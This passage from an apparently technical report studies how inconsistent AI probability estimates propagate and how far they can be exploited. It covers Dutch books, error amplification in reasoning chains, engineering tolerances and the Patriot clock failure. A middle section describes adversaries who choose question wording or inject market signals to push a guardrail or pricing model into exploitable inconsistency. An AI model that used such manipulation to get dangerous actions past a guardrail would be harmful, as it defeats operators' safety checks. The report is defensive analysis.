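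If each step depends only on the one before, with a sensitivity of 1.3, an error of 0.01 grows to 1.3¹⁰ × 0.01, or about 0.14, after ten steps. With a sensitivity of 0.7, it shrinks to about 0.0003. Even if every step then adds a new error of 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.033, however long the chain is. But errors can still grow when sensitivities are low if every step depends on all the earlier ones. With a sensitivity of 0.3 to each earlier step, an error is multiplied by 0.3 × 1.3⁹, or about 3.2, by the tenth later step, because it reaches that step by many routes.

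Li and colleagues prove that errors shrink in one simple setting, where a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) learns to fit linear or quadratic functions by gradient descent. Each step uses the original data again and moves the estimate closer to the right answer, so later steps correct earlier errors. A guardrail would have a similar chance to correct its errors if it used the plant's records again at each step, but not if it used only its previous conclusion.

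The evidence for language models is less reassuring. Li and colleagues trained three small models to carry out graph algorithms in text, such as finding the shortest path in a network of ten points. Losses rose steeply with the number of steps for all three models. The table gives results for the shortest-path task at five steps.

| Model | Measured gap in loss | Bound | Bound divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
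| Qwen-1.5B | 0.83 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.11 | 320,000 | 150,000 |
| Llama-1B | 1.84 | 4,300,000 | 2,300,000 |

A bound eight times too high could still be useful for planning, but one two million times too high is no help in setting a tolerance. Most of the difference comes from C₂, which was about 6 for Qwen and over 3,000 for Llama. The bound was better for comparing versions of one model. For both Llama and Gemma, it ranked three training methods in the same order as the measured gaps.

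Reducing amplification can also make individual steps less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen with its weights rounded to one bit, amplification on Dijkstra's algorithm, another shortest-path method, fell from 34.4 to 9.3. The summed errors of the individual steps rose from 1.8 to 2.9, but accuracy improved from 73.1% to 76.2%. On the task in the table, amplification fell only from 177 to 144, while the summed errors rose from 2.3 to 3.6 and accuracy dropped from 75.3% to 69.6%. An operator who looked only at the amplification factor would have chosen the less accurate model for that task.

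### Measuring amplification from outside

Computing these sensitivities requires access to a model's internals, which operators who use a commercial model over the internet do not have. They can still change an intermediate answer and see how much the final answer changes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, did this for teams of agents, which are language models that send each other messages. They ran each task with and without an inserted error, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on, then combined the estimates along the paths that messages take between agents.

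The results predicted how strongly whole teams would react to an error when working on new tasks. Across three Qwen models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured reactions was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the team's structure. The predicted sizes of the reactions were less reliable, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can therefore help find the most fragile design, but it is too imprecise to confirm that a system meets a numerical limit. It also measures differences in content, so an operator with a limit on probabilities would have to repeat the measurements using probabilities.

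An error in information that all agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4. This resembles the difference between shared and independent errors in repeated updating. For example, if the plant description gives the wrong capacity for the relief valve, many sub-questions will get wrong answers for the same reason, and splitting the question into more parts will not help.

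*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the amplification factor, which is the error rate of a team of agents divided by that of a single agent. A value below 1 means that working as a team removes more errors than it adds. An operator can use the factor to decide whether to split up the work, but not to find which step to repair.

### Whether models recover from early errors

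A common rule of thumb estimates the chance that a whole chain of inferences is correct by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps. *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026) calculates that with 92% reliability per step, a chain of three steps is entirely correct 78% of the time and a chain of six 61% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to show that a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake, where p is the reliability per step. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The rule assumes that reliability stays constant, that steps fail independently, and that mistakes are never corrected, but language models violate all three assumptions.

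A model can become less reliable as its mistakes accumulate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, asked them to keep a running total as words arrived, and replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones. The more wrong totals there were in a model's context, the less accurate it was at the hundredth turn, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly. Larger models also lost accuracy. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong, apparently because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first. A monitoring system might therefore do better if the model's past estimates are left out of its context, provided that the software keeps the current one.

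The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that the model wrote out at every step remained reliable where the running total had failed. Updating the counter only meant adding 1, while updating the total required a lookup and a two-digit addition.

To test whether a model recovers from an error, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The school problems were easy enough that the model usually ignored the corrupted step, but changing a number in multistep arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A model trained specifically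 for reasoning passed on fewer errors. A guardrail that recovers well on simple test questions may therefore fail on hard cases.

Newer reasoning models can look very robust in such tests. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine models, which recovered in most cases. Early disturbances did more damage than late ones. After a wrong step, the reasoning became 9% to 32% longer in eight models and about 390% longer in the ninth. However, the test included only problems that all nine models could already solve.

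Models are much worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into solutions to school mathematics problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, although the error remained uncorrected in their written reasoning. When these models or a small Qwen model reached a wrong result in their own reasoning on the unaltered problems, the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of cases. Some of this difference may arise because models make their own mistakes mainly on problems they find hard, while inserted errors also land on easy ones. Either way, a test with inserted errors is likely to overstate how often a system in use will recover from its own mistakes.

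Early steps deserve the most checking. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied competition mathematics in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* and found that over 85% of the points where a small model's reasoning went wrong lay in the first 30% of the text. They then restarted failed attempts from the last valid step. At least one new attempt succeeded for more than 20% of them, but none did for the rest. The plant guardrail answers its lowest-level questions first, so checking would naturally begin with those.

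Checking a whole chain at once can miss errors, because a step that follows correctly from a false statement looks sound. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) describes a method that judges each step using only the earlier statements that have passed the same check. The method repeats this over many runs, includes each doubtful statement in a share of them proportional to its score, and averages the results. On long artificial chains it had an F1 score of 90.3%, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct. On one set of more ordinary reasoning, though, it did no better than a model that judged the whole chain at once.

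The method also requires about 1,200 runs, or 12,000 judgements by a model, to score a ten-step chain to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, according to You and colleagues' formula. An operator might do this when approving a new guardrail, but is unlikely to do it for each proposed change. The formula covers only sampling error, so if the judging model accepts a bad inference, more runs will not reveal the mistake.

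## When someone exploits the inconsistency on purpose

The calculations so far assume that inconsistencies are accidental, and accidental ones often cancel out or make no difference to a decision. Someone who stands to gain from a system's inconsistencies can look for the ones that change decisions. To calculate how much such an adversary could gain, theorists treat the stated probabilities as prices for bets.

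### A Dutch book from three stock forecasts

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair at the stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned only in passing that anyone who breaks the laws of probability is exposed to one, and philosophers still debate what he meant to show by it. Bruno de Finetti later proved that stated probabilities obey those laws exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them.

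A bettor can exploit the inconsistency in the three stock-return probabilities from Andrews and Sarkar used earlier to calculate a distance. The probabilities are 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. A one-unit bet on an event costs the event's stated probability and pays 1 if the event happens. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit on the combined range.

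| Return | Bet bought at 0.4000 | Bet bought at 0.3833 | Bet sold at 0.8167 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | +0.0111 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.1333 | +0.2056 | −0.0611 | +0.0111 |
| Anything else | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | +0.2722 | +0.0111 |

The payouts always cancel because the two narrow ranges together make up the wide one. The bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.0111 for a total stake of one unit, without knowing anything about the stock. The profit is hypothetical, since nobody trades on these forecasts.

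### Why the largest sure loss equals the distance to coherence

The distance to coherence for these answers is also 0.0111, and the two figures always agree. Let bᵢ be the stake on event i, negative if the bettor sells, and let the sizes of all the stakes add up to at most 1. In the notation used earlier for the distance, the bettor's profit if outcome j happens is

Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ),

and the guaranteed profit is the smallest of these figures over all outcomes.

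No bettor can guarantee a profit larger than the distance t. By the definition of t, there are coherent probabilities qᵢ, each within t of the corresponding stated answer pᵢ. If these were correct, the bettor's average profit would be Σ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most t because the stakes add up to at most 1. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit, so it is also at most t.

To see that the bettor can reach t, imagine an opponent who picks the coherent probabilities to keep the bettor's average profit low. If the opponent picks first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the answer with the largest gap and gains that gap. The opponent therefore does best to pick the coherent set whose largest gap is smallest, and that gap is t. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, the order of the choices makes no difference, so a bettor who moves first can also secure t.

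The loss a bettor can force depends on how the rules limit the stakes. With no limit, any inconsistency allows an unlimited loss, since the bettor can keep doubling the bets. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that the maximum loss equals the largest-gap distance when the total stake is capped, and the summed distance when each bet is capped at one unit, because the bettor can then profit from every gap at once.

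The limit on a bettor's stakes can change which model is safer. Of the two models compared earlier, A had one large gap and B had many small ones. A bettor with a total stake of one unit could take more from A, but a bettor allowed one unit on each answer could take three times as much from B as from A.

*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) also considers caps on the money that each side sets aside to cover possible losses. Jev gave separate probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which was correct, and they added up to 114% on average. Someone who bought a one-unit bet on each label at those prices would pay 1.14 units and be certain to get back 1. They would lose 12% of the money they paid, but only 4.7% of the total stake of 3 units. A limit on inconsistency must therefore specify which amount the loss is compared with.

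A bettor exploiting the inconsistency can choose which probabilities to bet against. In one example, three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, are priced at 10%, 80% and 70%. Selling bets on all three guarantees a profit of 0.20 per unit staked, and leaving out the 10% outcome raises the guaranteed profit to 0.25.

The logarithmic measure that Paleka and colleagues use comes from another cap, a fixed subsidy of $1 for an automated market maker. Their bettor trades with this market maker, which moves its price after each trade. Their cut-off of 0.01 corresponds to a sure profit of one cent. Answers of 89% and 1% for an event and its negation would yield nearly six cents, because a small subsidy buys large positions when prices are close to 0 or 1.

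### From an acceptable loss to a limit

If the total stake is at most S, the sure loss is at most t × S. An operator who can accept a loss of L therefore needs

t ≤ L / S.

Suppose a company buys and sells contracts on machine failures at prices set by a model. It lets each customer stake up to 50,000 units and can accept losing 100 units to any customer. The limit is then 100/50,000, or 0.2 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B's average distance on the stock questions was 0.21 points, so even a model that did well in that test would slightly exceed the limit.

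If the customer can place the same set of bets n times, the total stake is nS and the limit falls to L/(nS). With 100 repetitions, the limit is 0.002 points. Rounding answers to four decimal places can by itself create an inconsistency of 0.005 points, so no model that rounds this way is guaranteed to meet the limit. If customers can repeat their bets freely, the company has to cap the total stake over a period, because it cannot make the model consistent enough.

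When the plant guardrail allows a change instead of blocking it, it saves 1 unit if the change is harmless and loses 99 if it is harmful. Someone who sold a 100-unit contract on harm for 1 unit would gain and lose the same amounts. The stake in each decision is therefore 100 units, the sum of the two losses, c₁ + c₂. An operator can estimate this sum even for decisions that involve no market. With a stake of 100 units, an acceptable loss of 0.2 units gives a limit of 0.2 percentage points, the same as the regret bound.

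### Losses from inconsistent updates

An adversary can also exploit inconsistency over time. Reason and colleagues adapt a classic argument to calculate the largest loss this can cause. In the earlier fault example, the model's probability of no fault is 70% today. After the test, it is equally likely to be 50% or 80%, which averages 65%.

The adversary makes three trades, all at prices that the model's own probabilities imply:

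1. Before the test, the adversary sells the model's owner a contract that pays 1 unit if there is no fault, for 0.70.
2. At the same time, the adversary pays the owner 0.65 for a promise to hand over, after the test, whatever the "no fault" contract is then worth at the model's new probability.
3. After the test, the adversary buys a "no fault" contract from the owner at the new price.

If the new price is 0.80, the owner pays 0.80 to keep the promise and receives 0.80 for the contract. If it is 0.50, both amounts are 0.50. The two "no fault" contracts cancel each other whether or not there is a fault. This leaves the 0.70 the owner paid and the 0.65 the owner received, a certain loss of 0.05.

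Reason and colleagues limit the stake by requiring the owner to have enough money at every moment to cover the largest possible payment on the contracts sold. They prove that the largest sure loss is then

D / (1 + D)

of the owner's initial wealth. For a yes-or-no event, D is the difference between the current probability and the expected later one. Here D is 0.05, so the loss is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. If the same inconsistency recurred, each round would leave the owner with 1/1.05 of the previous wealth, and more than half would be gone after 15 rounds.

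For predictions with many possible values, such as a temperature, D is the largest difference in the probability of any set of values. The incoherence ratio uses a different measure of the discrepancy, which gives only a minimum for this loss. A low ratio therefore does not protect against someone who looks for the most profitable contract.

### Average cases and the worst reachable case

An operator who expects only accidental errors can judge a model by its average inconsistency, weighted by how often each kind of question comes up. But an adversary, or anyone else who wants a guardrail to let a dangerous action through, can choose the question and its wording. The relevant figure is then the largest inconsistency among all the questions and wordings they can use.

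Even a model that is consistent on average can be much less consistent on some questions. GPT-OSS-120B's average sure loss was 0.2% of the stake, but Andrews and Sarkar found a loss of at least 0.5% in 15 of 100 combinations of stock and date, and at least 1% in 6 of them. If 6% of questions allow a loss of at least 1%, someone who tries ten at random has a 46% chance of finding one, and fifty tries raise the chance to 95%. An adversary who understands the model would not need to search at random.

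An exploiter who controls the wording can make the inconsistency worse. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the user to the same questions about stocks, and most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent. Inconsistency increased most when the user guessed that "the probability is around 70%" or expressed optimism, and average inconsistency could rise about tenfold. A model might reasonably treat a user's optimism as weak evidence about the stock, but that would only justify changing the answers in ways that keep them consistent with one another.

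A low median can hide such weaknesses. Dragonevskiy decided in advance to treat inconsistency as negligible if the median was below 0.05, and a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.0001. Yet when Dragonevskiy compared the model's answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with its answers to true-or-false questions in English, a bettor could have gained an average of 0.064 per unit staked. The gain was above 0.25 for 13% of the statements, so the two answers to each of those differed by more than 50 percentage points. These statements account for at least half of the average. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.15, and the gain was above 0.25 for a quarter of the statements.

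The 7-billion-parameter model's inconsistency was also concentrated in certain topics. In tests that negated or reworded a statement, its median inconsistency was zero for questions about capital cities, but 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, out of a maximum of 0.5. An average over all topics would be little use to an operator whose adversary can choose the topic. These are small models, and Dragonevskiy had to discard some early results because of faults in how the experiment read the answers, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to larger systems.

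In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) let language models set prices for competing firms in simulated markets. They changed how market information was presented to one firm's model without changing the market itself. This shifted that firm's prices, and the other firms' responses then affected their own profits. Averaging results over several kinds of change hid how damaging the worst ones were, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

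In these simulations, demand was fixed and the models had the figures that determined it, so the added comments contained nothing useful. In a real market, similar comments could be informative and worth responding to. The experiment measured prices and profits, not the consistency of stated probabilities, but it does show that changing how information is presented to one system can affect others financially.

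For the plant, a worst-case limit could be a hundred times stricter. With the mix of 10,000 yearly changes described earlier, an error of 0.5 percentage points in every estimate caused a loss of 50 units a year. If every decision were the worst possible case, the total stake would be 1,000,000 units, and keeping the loss to 50 units would require a limit of 0.005 points. If outsiders could influence only 100 of the decisions, the limit for those would be 0.5 points again. Restricting who can submit cases, and how many, may therefore achieve more than improving the model.

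### What limits an adversary

Finding the most profitable set of bets can be as hard as deciding whether the probabilities are coherent, so an adversary with limited computing power may miss some opportunities. Logical induction is a theory of rational belief based on this idea. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers a reasoner that gives probabilities to logical statements and revises them each day. The reasoner meets the theory's standard if no trading strategy whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days can reliably make money by trading at prices set by those probabilities. The paper states a theorem that a computer program can meet this standard, although no program can foresee every logical consequence of what it knows.

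However, the standard concerns only the long run. A lemma used in *Logical Induction* (2016) implies that a reasoner that meets the standard would still meet it if its prices were changed on any finite number of days. Such a reasoner could therefore be badly inconsistent on the day of a critical decision. The theory shows that a reasoner can resist computationally limited adversaries without being perfectly coherent, but it does not establish how much inconsistency is tolerable.

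Dragonevskiy's version is easier to apply because it limits how many statements a trader can combine in one set of bets. The most a trader limited to k statements can gain is the distance found by checking up to k statements at a time, so a trader limited to five of the six statements in the earlier gene example gains nothing. An operator who expects adversaries to combine at most three statements could therefore test groups of three.

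This is safe only if the operator is right about the adversary. Simple inconsistencies are easy to find. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a small network learned to put 75% of its stake on combinations that could guarantee a profit, up from about 50%, without being told which ones they were. The operator also has to rule out every good opportunity, because an adversary needs only one.

Restrictions on stakes can help too. De Bona and Finger prove that some inconsistencies cannot be exploited if every bet must be the same size. For instance, suppose the model in the gene example gave 95%, instead of certainty, to the presence of at least two genes. With each of the three genes at 60%, the expected number present is 1.8, so the highest coherent probability for "at least two" is half that, or 90%. To exploit the inconsistency, a bettor must sell two units on "at least two" for every unit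 bought on each gene, which guarantees a gain of 0.1 for a total stake of 5. With equal stakes, no combination of bets guarantees a gain. But an adversary who could open two accounts might get around such a rule, so it is weaker than a cap on the total stake.

A system can also refuse bets, as bookmakers do when they offer one price to buyers and a lower one to sellers. If it gives each probability as a range and accepts bets only at the end that is worse for the bettor, it avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits inside all the ranges. If each range extends by t on either side of the stated probability, such a set exists when the distance to coherence is at most t. For the three stock answers, ranges of 0.0112 on either side would be enough to prevent the Dutch book.

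The drawback of refusal is that the system sometimes gives no usable answer. If a guardrail's range runs from 0.5% to 2.9% and its threshold is 1%, the range does not determine what to do, so either a person has to decide or the guardrail has to block the change. This is reasonable if such cases are rare. A system whose ranges all run from 0% to 100% is useless, even though it can never suffer a sure loss.

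### Whether an adviser that places no bets can lose

Dutch books may seem irrelevant to most AI systems that state probabilities, because those systems do not bet. Scientists have long made a similar objection. Malinsky notes in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk* that Dutch book arguments have rarely persuaded scientists to change their statistical methods, partly because they feel they "don't bet".

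Schervish and colleagues reply that choosing one action over another amounts to accepting a bet. Their example is a statistician who must decide between two hypotheses and always accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the first, however noisy the data are. With fairly precise data, preferring a 5% risk to a 10% risk makes sense only if the first hypothesis has a probability of at least 72.2%. With noisier data, preferring 5% to 1% makes sense only if that probability is at most 69.8%. If each choice is scaled to a stake of one unit, the two together lose 0.024 more than the alternatives, whichever hypothesis is true. They also find that nobody can exploit some arbitrary-looking habits, such as always using the standard 5% test of whether a quantity is exactly zero.

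The same thing can happen to someone who takes advice from an AI. Suppose an operator must decide whether to reduce the load and whether to call a technician, and both decisions depend on whether a pump is faulty. Reducing the load wastes 1 unit if the pump is sound, and not reducing it loses 99 if the pump is faulty, so the threshold for reducing it is a 1% probability of a fault. Calling a technician wastes 2 units if the pump is sound, and not calling one loses 98 if it is faulty, so the threshold for calling is 2%. Assume the losses add up. The AI gives a 0.5% probability of a fault when asked about the load, but 2.9% when asked about the technician.

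| Choices | Loss if the pump is faulty | Loss if the pump is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the load, call the technician (as advised) | 99 | 2 |
| Reduce the load, do not call the technician | 98 | 1 |

Following the advice loses 1 unit more in both cases, even though nobody has placed a bet or tried to exploit the system. If the thresholds were just inside 0.5% and 2.9%, the certain loss would approach 2.4 units. This is the theorem's limit, which is the total stake of the two decisions (200 units) multiplied by the distance to coherence (0.012).

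A guaranteed loss of this kind is possible only when decisions have different thresholds. If a guardrail with a single threshold allows one of two identical changes and blocks the other, its total loss is 99 units if such changes are harmful and 1 if they are not. That is the average of the losses from allowing both and blocking both, so neither alternative is better in every case. The guardrail may still have made the wrong choice for one of the changes, and the regret bound covers that loss. The Dutch book limit matters more for an adviser that many people consult about decisions with different thresholds, because contradictions between its answers can then lead to a larger total loss than other choices would have, whatever the outcome.

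## How engineers set tolerances and how far the analogy holds

No machine part has exactly the intended size, no computer stores every number exactly, and no instrument measures without error. Engineers decide how much deviation to accept by working out how it affects the finished product. Their methods can help set a tolerance for inconsistency in an AI's probabilities, but they rest on assumptions that an AI system may not meet.

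### Fitting machine parts together

Suppose a machine holds ten parts in a row, and each part may be up to 0.1 mm longer or shorter than its design length. If every part is too long by the full 0.1 mm, the row is 1.0 mm too long. Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, calls this worst-case stacking. For n parts, each with a tolerance of T, the row is certain to be within nT of its design length if every part is within its tolerance.

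The other standard method treats the lengths as random. If the deviations are independent, some parts will be too long and others too short, so the deviations partly cancel. The total tolerance is then the root-sum-square of the individual ones:

√(T₁² + … + Tₙ²), or T√n if they are all equal.

For the ten parts, this is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32 mm. The usual version assumes each length follows a normal distribution centred on the design length, with a standard deviation of one third of the tolerance. About 99.7% of rows are then within 0.32 mm of the intended length.

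The choice of method affects the cost of the parts. If the row must be within 0.5 mm of its design length, worst-case stacking requires each part to be within 0.05 mm, while root-sum-square allows 0.16 mm. Scholz notes that worst-case limits are often uneconomical for long chains, and that the worst case rarely happens unless someone picks the parts deliberately.

Root-sum-square depends above all on independence, which can fail when several parts come from the same process or when heat expands all of them. In practice, more assemblies failed than the method predicted. One reason is that a machine's average output is rarely exactly on the design length. If a machine makes every part 0.02 mm too long, those errors add up in full. Mansoor proposed a correction in 1963, which allows each part's average to be off by up to a share η of its tolerance. The shifts add up as in the worst case, and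 the remaining variation combines by root-sum-square:

total tolerance = ηnT + (1 − η)T√n.

With η = 0.2, the total for ten parts is 0.45 mm instead of 0.32 mm. For 100 parts, it is 2.8 mm, nearly three times the root-sum-square figure of 1.0 mm. The gap widens because the shifts grow in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n.

### Rounding errors in numerical computing

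Numerical analysts, who study how computers calculate, separate the size of an error from the sensitivity of the problem. Suppose a program should calculate f(x) but returns a slightly different number, y. The forward error is the distance between y and f(x). *What Is Backward Error?* (Higham, 2020) defines the backward error as the size of the smallest change to the data, Δx, that would make the returned answer exactly right, so that y = f(x + Δx).

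For example, a program that returns 1.414 for the square root of 2 has a forward error of about 0.015%. Its backward error is about 0.03%, because 1.414 is the exact square root of 1.999396, which differs from 2 by that much. If the 2 came from a measurement accurate only to 0.1%, the answer is as accurate as the measurement justifies.

The condition number links the two errors. It is the factor by which a small relative change in the data grows or shrinks on its way to the result, and it gives the rule

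forward error ≈ condition number × backward error (at most).

A guide on Netlib, a repository of numerical software, derives the rule by approximating the function with a straight line near x. A change of Δx then changes the result by about f′(x) × Δx. The relative change in the result is therefore about the relative change in x multiplied by the condition number, which is the absolute value of x × f′(x)/f(x). For the square root, the condition number is ½, so a 0.03% change in x produces the forward error of 0.015%.

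Subtraction can have a much larger condition number. The difference between 1,000 and 999 is 1, but if the first number is 0.1% too high, the difference becomes 2. An error of 0.1% in the input has become an error of 100% in the result, so the condition number is 1,000. The result would be this sensitive to the data even if the computer subtracted exactly, so a better program would not help.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

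A subtraction of this kind contributed to the deaths of 28 soldiers on 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A Patriot air-defence battery was operating there but did not engage the Scud. The US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the system's computer handled time.

The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted this count into seconds, with only 24 binary digits of precision. One tenth has no finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the converted time was about 0.0001% too small. The radar processed signals only from a small area around the predicted position, and the longer the system ran, the further this area moved from the target.

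| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The computer scientist Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the rounding error alone does not explain this. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are 0.0001% too small, the difference between them is also 0.0001% too small, which is negligible. But during the Gulf conflict, programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some of the places in the software that needed it. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

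Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds. If only one of the times has an error, the condition number of their difference is about 360,000. The relative error was 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Multiplying the two gives a relative error of 0.34 in the difference, so the program would calculate 1.34 seconds instead of 1. The old conversion would have caused no trouble if the program had used it everywhere. The damage came from an inconsistency between two versions of the same quantity, each accurate to about one part in a million.

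Nobody had turned the known error into an operating limit. The designers expected a Patriot battery to run for only a few hours in one place, mainly against aircraft. On 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The shift is proportional to running time, and the system loses a target when it reaches 50%, which happens after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not work out how long a battery could safely run because they presumed that nobody would run one long enough to lose targets. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

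An accurate clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Guard bands and decision rules

An inspector who checks a part against its tolerance knows only the measured value, which may differ from the true one. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) that reproduces the standard document JCGM 106, explains how to decide under this uncertainty. The inspector needs a decision rule, which states in writing how measurement uncertainty affects whether a part passes.

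The simplest approach, simple acceptance, is to accept every item whose measured value is within the tolerance. An item that measures almost exactly on the limit then has about a 50% chance of being wrongly accepted or rejected. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body for laboratories, argues that simple acceptance criteria cannot by themselves define a valid decision rule. OIML describes simple acceptance as widely used, but usually with a limit on the measurement uncertainty.

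Under a stricter rule, the inspector accepts an item only if its measured value is inside the limit by some margin, called a guard band. If the guard band is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement and the errors are normally distributed, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% probability of violating the limit.

But a guard band also rejects good items. In one of OIML's examples, a factory makes resistors that should be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms, and about 10 in every 100 are not. The factory tests them with a meter that has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, and accepts only those that measure within 0.18 ohms of 1,500. The table shows what happens to an average batch of 100.

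| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Resistor within tolerance | 83 | 7 |
| Resistor outside tolerance | 1 | 9 |

Testing reduces the share of bad resistors among those sold from 10% to about 1%, but the factory also rejects 7 good ones. OIML calls the probability of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a given meter and factory, moving the acceptance limit to reduce one risk always increases the other, but a better meter can reduce both.

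The direction of the guard band depends on which mistake is worse. If police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, and their radar has an uncertainty of 2%, they should issue a ticket only when it reads 107 km/h or more. OIML describes the choices of tolerance and acceptance limit as "business or policy decisions" because they depend on the consequences of the mistakes.

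### Applying the methods to AI probabilities

Distance to coherence measures how far the stated probabilities must move to become a valid set. It is the nearest counterpart of backward error, but the match is not exact. Higham describes a calculation that may have no backward error, in which a computer multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. In the correct table, the rows are all proportional to one another. If rounding spoils these proportions, no pair of lists could have produced the table. Similarly, no distribution could have produced incoherent probabilities. Higham therefore allows changes to the answer as well as to the data, and distance to coherence measures a change to the answers.

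The counterpart of the condition number is the sensitivity of the decision near its threshold. At the industrial plant, blocking a change is better than allowing it by 100p − 1 units, where p is the probability of harm. The formula for the condition number gives

p / |p − 0.01|,

and an error towards the threshold changes the action when its relative size multiplied by this number exceeds 1.

| Correct probability of harm | Condition number | Relative error that changes the action |
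|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.02 | 98% |
| 2% | 2 | 50% |
| 1.1% | 11 | 9% |
| 1.01% | 101 | 1% |

A large condition number can be harmless here, although it would normally worry an engineer. At 1.01%, an error of 1% is enough to reverse the decision, but this loses only 0.01 units because the two actions are almost equally good. The regret bound is therefore a better basis for a tolerance, while the condition number is useful for finding cases where a small inconsistency can change the action.

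Guard bands are directly useful when an operator tests a whole model. Suppose the tolerance for a model's average distance to coherence is 0.2 percentage points, and the test estimates that average with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 points. With a guard band of 0.04 points, the operator would accept a model only if its measured average was 0.16 points or less. The consumer's risk is the chance of approving a model that is too inconsistent, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting an acceptable one.

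A guard band on the guardrail's own threshold, such as blocking every change above 0.6% instead of 1%, is harder to justify. Suppose the guardrail's estimate is 0.8%, and the correct probability is equally likely to be 0.4% or 1.2%. Allowing the change loses 0.79 units on average and blocking it loses 0.99, so the guardrail should allow it, even though there is an even chance that the correct probability is above the threshold. A resistor just outside its tolerance counts as a failure, whereas allowing a change with a 1.2% probability of harm is only slightly worse than blocking it. A threshold below 1% makes sense if the model tends to understate the probability of harm, or if the operator wants to limit the regret on any single decision.

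### Where the analogy fails

Errors in an AI's answers are less likely to be independent than errors in machine parts. Ten sub-questions put to one model are like ten parts made on one machine, where Scholz warns that independence is doubtful. If the lengths of any two parts had a correlation of 0.5, the root-sum-square tolerance for the row of ten would rise from 0.32 mm to 0.74 mm. Mansoor's correction is a better guide, because persistent inconsistency behaves like a shifted average and noise from wording behaves like random variation. But it requires a limit on the persistent inconsistency, and without one the operator has to use the worst case. A chain of AI inferences can also amplify errors, which a row of parts cannot do, for example when a calculation divides by the probability of a rare event.

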